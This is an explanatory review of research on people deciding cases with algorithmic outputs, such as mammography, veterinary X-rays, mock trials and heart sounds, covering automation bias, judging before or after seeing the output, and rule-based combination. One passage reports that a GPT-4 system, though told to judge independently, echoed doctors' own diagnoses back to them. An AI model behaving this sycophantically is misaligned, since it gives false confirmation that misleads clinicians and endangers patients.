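# Designing the human role in decisions informed by algorithms: independence, order, explanation and training

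## What does a person add to an algorithm's output, and what goes wrong?

Many organisations now show an algorithm's output to the person deciding a case. A doctor sees a scan with one region marked, a judge sees a risk score for a defendant, a caseworker sees a flag on a benefit claim, and a police officer sees a list of faces that might match a photograph. The person still makes the final decision, at least formally. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have studied for years whether that person improves the decision, and how to arrange the work so that they do.

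A radiologist is reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The software has marked a region as possibly cancerous, but she sees nothing there that worries her. She must decide whether to recall the woman for more tests or clear the scan. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* presents this dilemma with software that has a better record than most experienced doctors.

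The radiologist is the decider, the person who makes or signs the decision after the algorithm produces its result. The operator is the hospital or screening unit that runs the software and gives her the results (the EU's AI Act calls this the "deployer"). The marked region is the output, a term that also covers scores, rankings, candidate lists, recommendations and written assessments. If she clears the scan, she overrides the output. Her unaided judgement is what she would have concluded without seeing the mark.

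### Why have a person there at all?

The usual answer is that a person can catch some of the software's mistakes. Catching the rare, serious ones matters most. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that in radiology or bail decisions, a person may be worth having even where the software is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided the person catches some of the very serious errors.

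However, one person can catch only some of an algorithm's errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial sepsis-warning model before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, explains that clinicians hadn't noticed because they see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge how a system performs across a population.

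A person may also know things that never reach the software, such as a caseworker who knows that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists contextual understanding and ethical judgement among the things people bring to a joint decision. This is plausible, but people usually assert it with more confidence than the evidence supports. Sánchez credits clinicians with an advantage in drawing out a patient's unstated preferences about care, but calls this a hypothesis that no direct comparison has established.

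A person also adds accountability. Software cannot bear responsibility for a decision, but a doctor or a judge can give reasons and face consequences. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. However, Sánchez notes that clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a right one.

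At a minimum, accountability requires a named person to be responsible for each decision. An organisation can easily meet that requirement without having anyone who can catch errors, which takes the ability to tell, case by case, when the output is wrong.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and discrimination

People over-rely on an algorithm when they accept a wrong output, and under-rely when they reject a correct one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) favour the idea, from earlier work, that people rely well when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This ability is called discrimination, a technical term unrelated to unfair treatment. Most discussion uses a less strict idea, treating over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite ends of a scale, so that the cure for too much trust is less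 trust.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a system answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 80 right. A decider who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. If a warning makes her more sceptical and she rejects one answer in five at random, she rejects 4 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones, and gets 68 right. Her over-reliance has fallen, but her decisions are worse. If she had shown some discrimination, rejecting 12 of the wrong answers and only 4 of the right ones, she would have got 88 right.

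For a related reason, agreement between person and machine is a poor guide to how the person treats advice. If the radiologist would have recalled the woman anyway, a matching output changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis therefore describe measures that use only the cases where the decider's first view and the output differ. These measures cover whether the decider moved to a right output after a wrong first view, and whether she held to a right first view against a wrong output.

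One mechanism behind bad reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. It can occur when a system misses a problem as well as when it raises a false alarm. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many errors in the test set. The bias may also not be specific to automation. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a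 human expert.

Anchoring happens when an early answer pulls later judgement towards it. An algorithm's output can be an anchor, but so can a person's own first impression, which then makes her too slow to accept a good output.

Where the judgement is a number, researchers can measure the pull directly, with a quantity they call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (output − first estimate)

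Suppose a caseworker puts a family's risk of eviction at 30%, the system's output is 70%, and she settles on 50%. Her weight of advice, the share of the distance to the output that she moved, is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that she ignored the output, and 1 means that she adopted it. The formula is undefined if her first estimate equals the output, because the denominator is then zero. It also doesn't show whether moving made her estimate more accurate. If the true risk was 60%, moving cut her error from 30 points to 10, but if it was 35%, moving raised her error from 5 points to 15.

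### Twenty-seven radiologists and twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scheme for classifying breast images. A category is not a diagnosis, but it helps doctors determine the next steps in a patient's care (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Beside each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

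| Group | Radiologists | Mean experience with mammography | Correct category, suggestion right | Correct category, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the system's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, even radiologists with more than ten years of mammography experience got fewer than half of the images right. The inexperienced readers were also more inclined than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the finding. They had some reason to defer to the system since, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, their median rating was nine out of ten for its accuracy and two out of ten for their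 own skill.

The percentages do not transfer to a working clinic. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The study also had no condition without suggestions, so the gap between the last two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The error rate matters most. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and Sánchez describes this 30% rate as far above that of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the very experienced group's figures imply about 71% correct overall. If one suggestion in twenty were wrong, and the radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, the figure would be about 80%. They might respond differently, though, because a reader who rarely meets an error may stop looking for one.

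The Swedish MASAI trial, whose results Sánchez summarises, tested a real AI system by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more frequent. These results are consistent with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because readers can be easily misled by wrong outputs and still benefit overall from a system that is mostly right. The trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

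### When the person discards a good output

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, although it becomes the more serious mistake as systems improve. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described his team's randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model beat 78% of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones, yet seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They gave it too little weight, a pattern the team named automation neglect.

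Something similar may have happened in a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first diagnoses, or had written poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation.

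In-Mind gives more general reasons. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something, and approving every output feels like failing to do the job. They also underestimate the system's accuracy, even when shown the statistics, and forgive human advisers more readily than machines.

### What the experiments show on average

Single experiments can support almost any view of this subject, so the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues has become the usual starting point. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. From these they calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

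The combination of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So AI usually helped people, but using only the better of the two would usually have worked better still on the measures the researchers chose.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the person made performance worse (g = −0.54). Both effects appeared in a single set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also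 good at knowing when to trust the output (discrimination, in the terms used above), though the meta-analysis did not test this. If they are right, a person who is weak at a task is unlikely to be a good check on a system that is strong at it.

Results for combinations of people and algorithms also varied by type of task. The estimated effect was negative when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as doctors, judges and caseworkers do in most decisions they make using an algorithm's output. It was positive when people created something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but not distinguishable from zero.

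These findings do not justify removing the person. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, so a person who prevents a rare disaster gets no extra credit. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online crowdworkers.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint covering only experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found similar results in an almost entirely new set of studies. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers) but, even though the models had improved, still did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone). Combinations did better where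 the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so its finer results need confirmation. In medicine, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance but teams outperformed both partners less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, urges caution about the favourable results because researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

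In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people cannot learn when to trust a system. When participants had both feedback and explanations of the output, people and algorithms together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.3, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. Still, the meta-analysis's poor average result may partly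 reflect participants' lack of any chance to learn, which many real decision-makers also lack.

### Four choices about the decider

Whoever sets up a human check must choose whether the decider answers to the operator or is independent of it. They must also choose the order of work. In a human-first order, the decider records a view before seeing the output and may then revise it, while in an AI-first order, the decider sees the output before the case or together with it. They also need to decide what to show beside the output, such as an explanation, a confidence level or the system's past accuracy, and how to train the decider, including whether she ever learns which of her decisions were wrong.

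## Should the person judge the case before seeing the output?

An operator can adopt the human-first order without changing the algorithm, by having the software withhold its output until the person has judged the case. This order is the most common form of cognitive forcing, meaning any interface rule that makes people think before they accept an output. Other forms show the output only on request or make the person wait for it. Early experiments with lay people favoured the human-first order. In later experiments with doctors and vets, it has mostly not improved accuracy and has sometimes reduced it.

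### How the order can help or hurt

If the software's mark is already on the screen when a radiologist opens a mammogram, it can anchor her judgment. She looks at that region first and may search it for signs of cancer at the expense of the rest of the image. If she instead reads the whole scan and records her view before seeing the mark, she can weigh a wrong mark against her own reading. She will also notice when she and the software disagree, which she might miss if she hadn't formed her own view.

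But people may be reluctant to change a view once they have recorded it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) connects this to older findings in psychology. People defend choices they have put effort into and look for evidence that they were right. They also regret a decision more when they have reversed it, even if the reversal improved the result. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. So a radiologist who has just cleared a scan may dismiss a correct mark from the algorithm that she would have taken seriously before she decided.

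Both mechanisms make the decider follow the output less. That lowers over-reliance and raises under-reliance, so whether decisions improve depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that a share e of the outputs is wrong. Suppose also that recording a view first raises accuracy by G points where the output is wrong, and lowers it by L points where the output is right. The human-first order then gives more correct decisions when

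e × G > (1 − e) × L

With G = 10 and L = 2, for example, forming a view first helps only if more than one output in six is wrong. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Ideally, forming a view first would also make people better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, so that G was large and L close to zero.

The order in which people see information also affects non-experts. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people in the United States rate products from Amazon after reading an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary changed opinions more when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar effect in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. If people who make decisions with an algorithm's output are no better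 at noticing its influence, asking them about it will be an unreliable way to measure it.

### Early experiments with lay people

Early support for having the person judge first came from two experiments, which *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes. In one of them, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then estimated again. They did better than people who saw the algorithm's estimate from the start and people who never saw it, although Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal.

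In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its answer did better and followed it less than people who saw its answer at once, though it still influenced every group to some extent. According to Fogliato and colleagues, cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept the AI's answer) also took extra time in such experiments, reduced people's trust in the AI and made them less willing to work with it.

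Other early results were less encouraging. In 2021, Fogliato and two other colleagues ran an experiment with a set-up like Green and Chen's. They detected no anchoring and no difference in performance between judging before and after seeing the prediction. In a 2019 experiment that Agudo and colleagues review, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer program's prediction. They adjusted their own predictions in only a minority of cases. This could have been stubbornness, but it could also have been good sense, since they knew the program was right only 68% of the time.

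Agudo and colleagues then ran two experiments using mock criminal cases and a screen modelled on a risk-assessment system from Catalonia's prisons. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. They also saw what they believed was an AI's estimate of guilt, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and then confirmed or modified the AI's estimate. The other group did these steps in reverse order.

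In the third case, 66% of the human-first group gave the correct verdict before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, compared with 37% of the AI-first group, who had already seen it. This gap compares unaided judgements with judgements made after bad advice. In a real case, the decision that matters is the one people make after seeing everything. When the human-first group then had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, only 43% were correct, compared with 34% of the AI-first group at the same step. That difference could easily be chance.

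Few people accepted the wrong assessment outright. In the human-first group of 74, 10 agreed with it and 32 gave the correct answer, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". Much of the harm from the wrong output therefore came from people hedging, including some who had been right before they saw it.

The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave the same result on a finer scale. The human-first group again judged more accurately before seeing the three wrong assessments. Afterwards, 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three cases right.

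### Forty X-rays of dogs

Most of these participants were unfamiliar with the work they were imitating. Fogliato and colleagues instead studied the question with 19 veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool gave the likelihood of every finding and put a red triangle beside any that it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray (the one-step workflow, or AI-first order). The other eight recorded their own findings, clicked a button to see the AI's output, and could then revise their answers (the two-step workflow, or human-first order).

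The correct answer was whatever at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked. The researchers deliberately chose images on which the panel had disagreed. Even so, about 93% of the possible findings were absent. Anyone who mostly answered "no" would therefore score well, so a difference of one or two points means more than it seems to.

| Measure | AI-first | Human-first |
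|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct, least disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct, least disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the reader found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The human-first radiologists agreed with the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were not clearly better at telling when to disagree. By the formula above, a loss of 2 points when the AI was right and a gain of 4 when it was wrong would make the human-first order worthwhile only if the AI erred on more than a third of findings, and it erred on 6%. These estimates are rough because there were so few radiologists, and the overall difference in accuracy between the two orders was not statistically significant.

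The evidence for anchoring itself is better, and comes from comparing findings just below and just above the 60% line. The AI rated these findings as almost equally likely, but only those above the line carried a triangle. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for human-first radiologists. The triangle evidently influenced radiologists who saw it from the start.

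The order made little difference when the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, which 67% of AI-first and 65% of human-first radiologists reported. The gap between the orders came from less serious findings, where the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. They had not planned to split the results by severity, but if the pattern holds up, a human-first rule may add the least protection for critical findings, where an operator most wants it.

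The radiologists almost never changed an answer once they had recorded it. The eight human-first readers revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than the readers on most measures, so keeping their first answer was a mistake in many of the remaining cases.

The researchers had expected the human-first order to take longer, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. This was probably because the human-first radiologists often spent very little time on the AI's results once they appeared. They nonetheless felt that the tool had slowed them down, rating its help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group.

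The study was artificial in several ways. The radiologists saw one image of each animal without its clinical history, and they knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer first

A larger trial with doctors also found little difference in overall accuracy. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In the AI-first order, 27 doctors saw the system's analysis before giving their own. In the human-first order, the other 43 wrote their diagnoses and next steps, pasted these into the system with the case, and then had to keep or revise their answers. The system could also compare its analysis with the doctor's, pointing out where they agreed and criticising each diagnosis.

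Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the human-first group 82%, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so it does not rule out a modest advantage for either order.

The 75% score for doctors without AI comes from the human-first group's initial answers, before they consulted the AI, rather than from a separate group. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain they would have made by looking at the case again without help. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

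The AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) than the human-first doctors on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would determine a patient's care. This was one of several secondary measures, so the result needs to be replicated before clinics rely on it. After consulting the AI, the human-first doctors improved their score on these decisions in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%, so they were far more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists.

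The human-first doctors also took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six of them had not followed the procedure on every case. Without those six, their group averaged 723 seconds, and the difference of about a minute and a half was significant. Together with the veterinary study, this suggests that the human-first order takes longer when people use the second step properly.

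The trial also found evidence that seeing the doctor's answers influenced the AI's own analysis. Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. After reading the transcripts, they suspected that it was not doing so, and checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each order. When the system had received the doctor's answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had received the case alone, its list included all three diagnoses of a doctor who had answered the same case separately 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

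The check was unplanned and covered only two of the cases, and the researchers used another AI model to decide which phrases matched. Still, the gap in diagnoses is too large to be chance. Everett and colleagues connect it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

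So either order can compromise independence, because the doctor may see the AI's answer before forming her own, or the AI may be given her diagnosis before it produces its list. The second problem is more misleading, because a doctor who sees her own diagnosis in the AI's list will tend to take it as confirmation. If the effect carries over to welfare work, a caseworker who tells a chatbot what she suspects before asking for its opinion may get only a better-worded version of her own suspicion.

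The operator can prevent this echo by running the AI on the case alone and storing its answer before giving it the decider's view. Telling the AI to ignore that view was evidently not enough. Image classifiers like the veterinary tool avoid the problem because they never receive the reader's opinion. The echo also complicates the trial's main comparison, because the human-first doctors got a less independent second opinion than the AI-first doctors. They might have done better with an AI that had not seen their views.

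### When the AI gets steadily worse

An operator most needs someone to notice when a system that used to work begins to fail, which neither of these experiments tested. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a failure. In the study, 18 final-year medical students and 30 doctors classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. They were told at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three.

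Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer, and answered again. The researchers expected the second group to be better at overriding the AI's wrong answers.

In the first block, when the AI was good, participants averaged 81%, which was worse than the AI alone. As the AI deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than the human-first group's own first answers. People and AI together therefore did worse throughout than the better of the two did alone. Over the whole experiment the order made no difference, but in the last block the AI-first group got 65% right and the human-first group only 52%. Every answer from the AI was wrong by then, so the human-first participants were following it almost half the time. Their unaided first answers had shown no significant decline from block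 to block, so many of them must have written down the correct answer and then given it up.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that, with a figure of 96% in mind, people who kept disagreeing with the system may have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell earlier in the experiment than their trust in the AI. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and even when asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed any.

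This explains why people gave way, but it doesn't fully explain why the human-first group did worse. Perhaps recording a view first made each disagreement more conspicuous, though the experiment did not test this. Human-first participants repeatedly saw a supposedly excellent system contradict an answer they had just committed to, without learning which was right, whereas AI-first participants had not yet committed to an answer when they saw the system's.

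In the last block, the researchers had also deliberately paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. They cannot tell whether the AI's errors or this mismatch produced the result. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have contributed. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, and real systems seldom drop from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the human-first order does harm, but better evidence that people can judge a case correctly at first and still give a wrong final answer.

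### Anchoring under time pressure

The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, but hospital staff usually have less time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how time pressure affects anchoring. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The participants first made the estimates without AI, then repeated them two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

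People first made estimates without the AI, and the second round was in effect AI-first, so the study did not compare the two orders. The first-round estimates let Rosbach and colleagues treat each final estimate as a mixture of the person's earlier estimate and the AI's, and work out the weights. Without the countdown, people gave a weight of 0.57 to their own earlier estimate and 0.41 to the AI's. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

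Seeing the AI's estimate reduced people's typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), someone who had started on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA testing switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate. In 29 others, someone switched from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing a correct estimate. Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but their average error was 28 points instead of 19.

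The AI probably didn't cause all of those switches. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. This inconsistency is less likely to explain the effect of the countdown, which appeared within the same people and the same AI-assisted round.

This result could support either order. If haste strengthens anchoring, people in a hurry have more to gain from judging the case before they see the output. But a judgment made in ten seconds is a poor one, and a person who knows that may abandon it as soon as the output appears. An experiment that varied both the order and the time available could show which of these effects matters more.

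### Why the results conflict

How often the AI was wrong explains part of the difference between the studies. The human-first order can only help when the output is wrong, which was the case for 6% of outputs in the veterinary study, a third in the mock trials and half in the heart-sound experiment. Researchers like to include plenty of errors so that they have enough to study, but this makes any method that increases scepticism look better. An operator whose system errs once in fifty cases should expect less benefit than the experiments show. But error rates cannot explain everything, since the human-first order did worst in the block where every output was wrong.

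Differences in skill may also explain the results. Judging the case first protects against a wrong output only if the person's judgment is usually right and they are prepared to defend it. The veterinary radiologists had years of practice and barely changed their answers. The heart-sound participants, many of them beginners, abandoned correct answers when a faulty machine disagreed. Within a single experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced staff, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. However, when Schlicker and colleagues adjusted for experience and self-rated skill, their conclusions did not change. People's belief in their own skill may matter more than the skill itself, and output that seems confident can weaken that belief.

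The experiments also differed in how strongly they held people to their first judgment, though all formally allowed revision. In the veterinary study, the radiologist's answers stood unless she changed them, which she seldom did. In the mock trials, the last screen no longer showed participants their own verdict and instead asked them to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. The advantage of having judged first disappeared at that step. Everett and colleagues required doctors to choose actively whether to keep or revise their first judgment, and the doctors revised often, usually for the better. None of the experiments varied this feature on its own, but it is easy to change, and an operator adopting the human-first order should at least make sure that the final screen does not use the algorithm's output as the starting point.

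Finally, it matters what happens when the decider and the AI disagree. In most of these experiments, the same person decided again, with no new information except that the AI disagreed. Keeping the first judgement and switching to the AI's were both common. The human-first order creates a record of the disagreement, which the AI-first order usually cannot, and an operator could use that record to bring in another person. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or committee should make the final decision in such cases. Alternatively, the operator could use a fixed rule to combine the two recorded judgements instead of asking the decider to reconsider.

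Relying on deciders to ask for help would be a mistake. When the veterinary radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group said they would consult a colleague in 22% of cases, and those in the human-first group in only 9%. Committing to a view first seems to have made the human-first group less curious about whether it was right. Sending every disagreement to a second person would also have been impractical, because the human-first radiologists still differed from the AI on between three and four findings per X-ray. An operator would have to choose which disagreements to send on, for instance those over critical findings where the AI's estimate was far from the 60% line. Fogliato and colleagues propose a similar check, which would require radiologists who see the AI's output first to write down a reason or get a second opinion before departing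 from it. They hope to keep the engagement they saw in the AI-first order while reducing the influence of wrong flags.

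## Should human and machine judge separately and be combined by a rule?

An operator can keep the human and machine judgements separate and use a fixed rule to combine them into a decision. In the arrangements described so far, one person sees the output and decides what to do about it. With a fixed rule, nobody has to judge whether the output is right, a task on which many people in the experiments made mistakes. The best-studied rule for yes-or-no decisions is the hybrid confirmation tree. Breast-screening programmes have tried related arrangements on hundreds of thousands of women.

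### The hybrid confirmation tree

Suppose a skin specialist is deciding whether a mole needs a biopsy. She looks at a photograph of it and records yes or no without seeing the software's answer, and the software classifies the same photograph without using hers. If the two answers match, that answer is the decision. If they differ, a second specialist looks at the photograph, also without seeing the software's answer, and makes the final decision.

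Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this procedure with ordinary advice, in which one person sees the AI's answer and decides. They used 10 existing datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, on subjects such as skin cancer, growths in the bowel, deepfake videos, news headlines and whether an offender would be rearrested. They simulated the trees using every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided. If the first person's answer matched the AI's, it stood. Otherwise, they used the second person's answer.

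The tree was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), though the gain for beer reviews was negligible. The share of cases that needed the second person ranged from 22%, when people judged whether book reviews were positive, to 49%, when they tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In four datasets, some people had also received an explanation with the AI's answer. The tree did better than these people in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results were on the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and so were almost useless as tiebreakers.

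These results come from recombining old answers, and a field trial might turn out differently. The people whose answers served as tiebreaks were working through an ordinary run of cases. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the software had disagreed on each case, and might look harder for something wrong. The first person might take less care, knowing that the software and a colleague could catch her mistakes. The tree also used more human labour than advice did, and Berger and colleagues did not test how people given advice would perform if they too could get a second opinion on a third of their cases.

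### What the rule gains, and what shared errors cost

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out how accurate the procedure should be. Let pH be the share of cases that each person gets right unaided, and pA the share that the AI gets right. The decision is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the tiebreaker is right too. If errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake on a case makes another's no more likely, then

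accuracy = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × pH + (1 − pH) × pA × pH

With pH = 0.70 and pA = 0.80, this is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 38% of cases, so a case takes 1.38 human judgements on average. A majority vote among three people with the same 70% accuracy, with the third voting only when the first two disagreed, would take 2.42 judgements per case and be right 78.4% of the time.

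Real errors are not independent. Across the 10 datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of disputes where it was wrong. People who received advice, by contrast, adopted a correct AI answer that contradicted their own 34% of the time and resisted a wrong one 80% of the time. The table applies these average rates to 100 imaginary cases with the accuracies above.

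| First person and AI | Cases | Right with advice | Right with the tree, if errors are independent | Right with the tree, at observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

Advice does badly in the 24 cases where the AI could have corrected the person, because people stick to their own answers. Someone who still rejected four in five of the AI's wrong answers would have to adopt 52% of its right ones, instead of 34%, to match the tree's 79.6%.

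Shared errors reduce the tree's right decisions by three in every 100. A blurred photograph or an odd-looking but harmless mole can mislead both specialists and the AI, and an AI trained on human-labelled examples may have learned human mistakes too. Hiding the AI's answer from the tiebreaker prevents it from influencing him, but the same photograph can still mislead him.

At 79.6%, the tree does no better than the AI alone, which gets 80% right. The tree's decision differs from the AI's only when two people in succession contradict the AI. That helps when both people are right and does harm when both are wrong. With independent errors, the tree therefore beats the AI alone only if

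pH² × (1 − pA) > (1 − pH)² × pA

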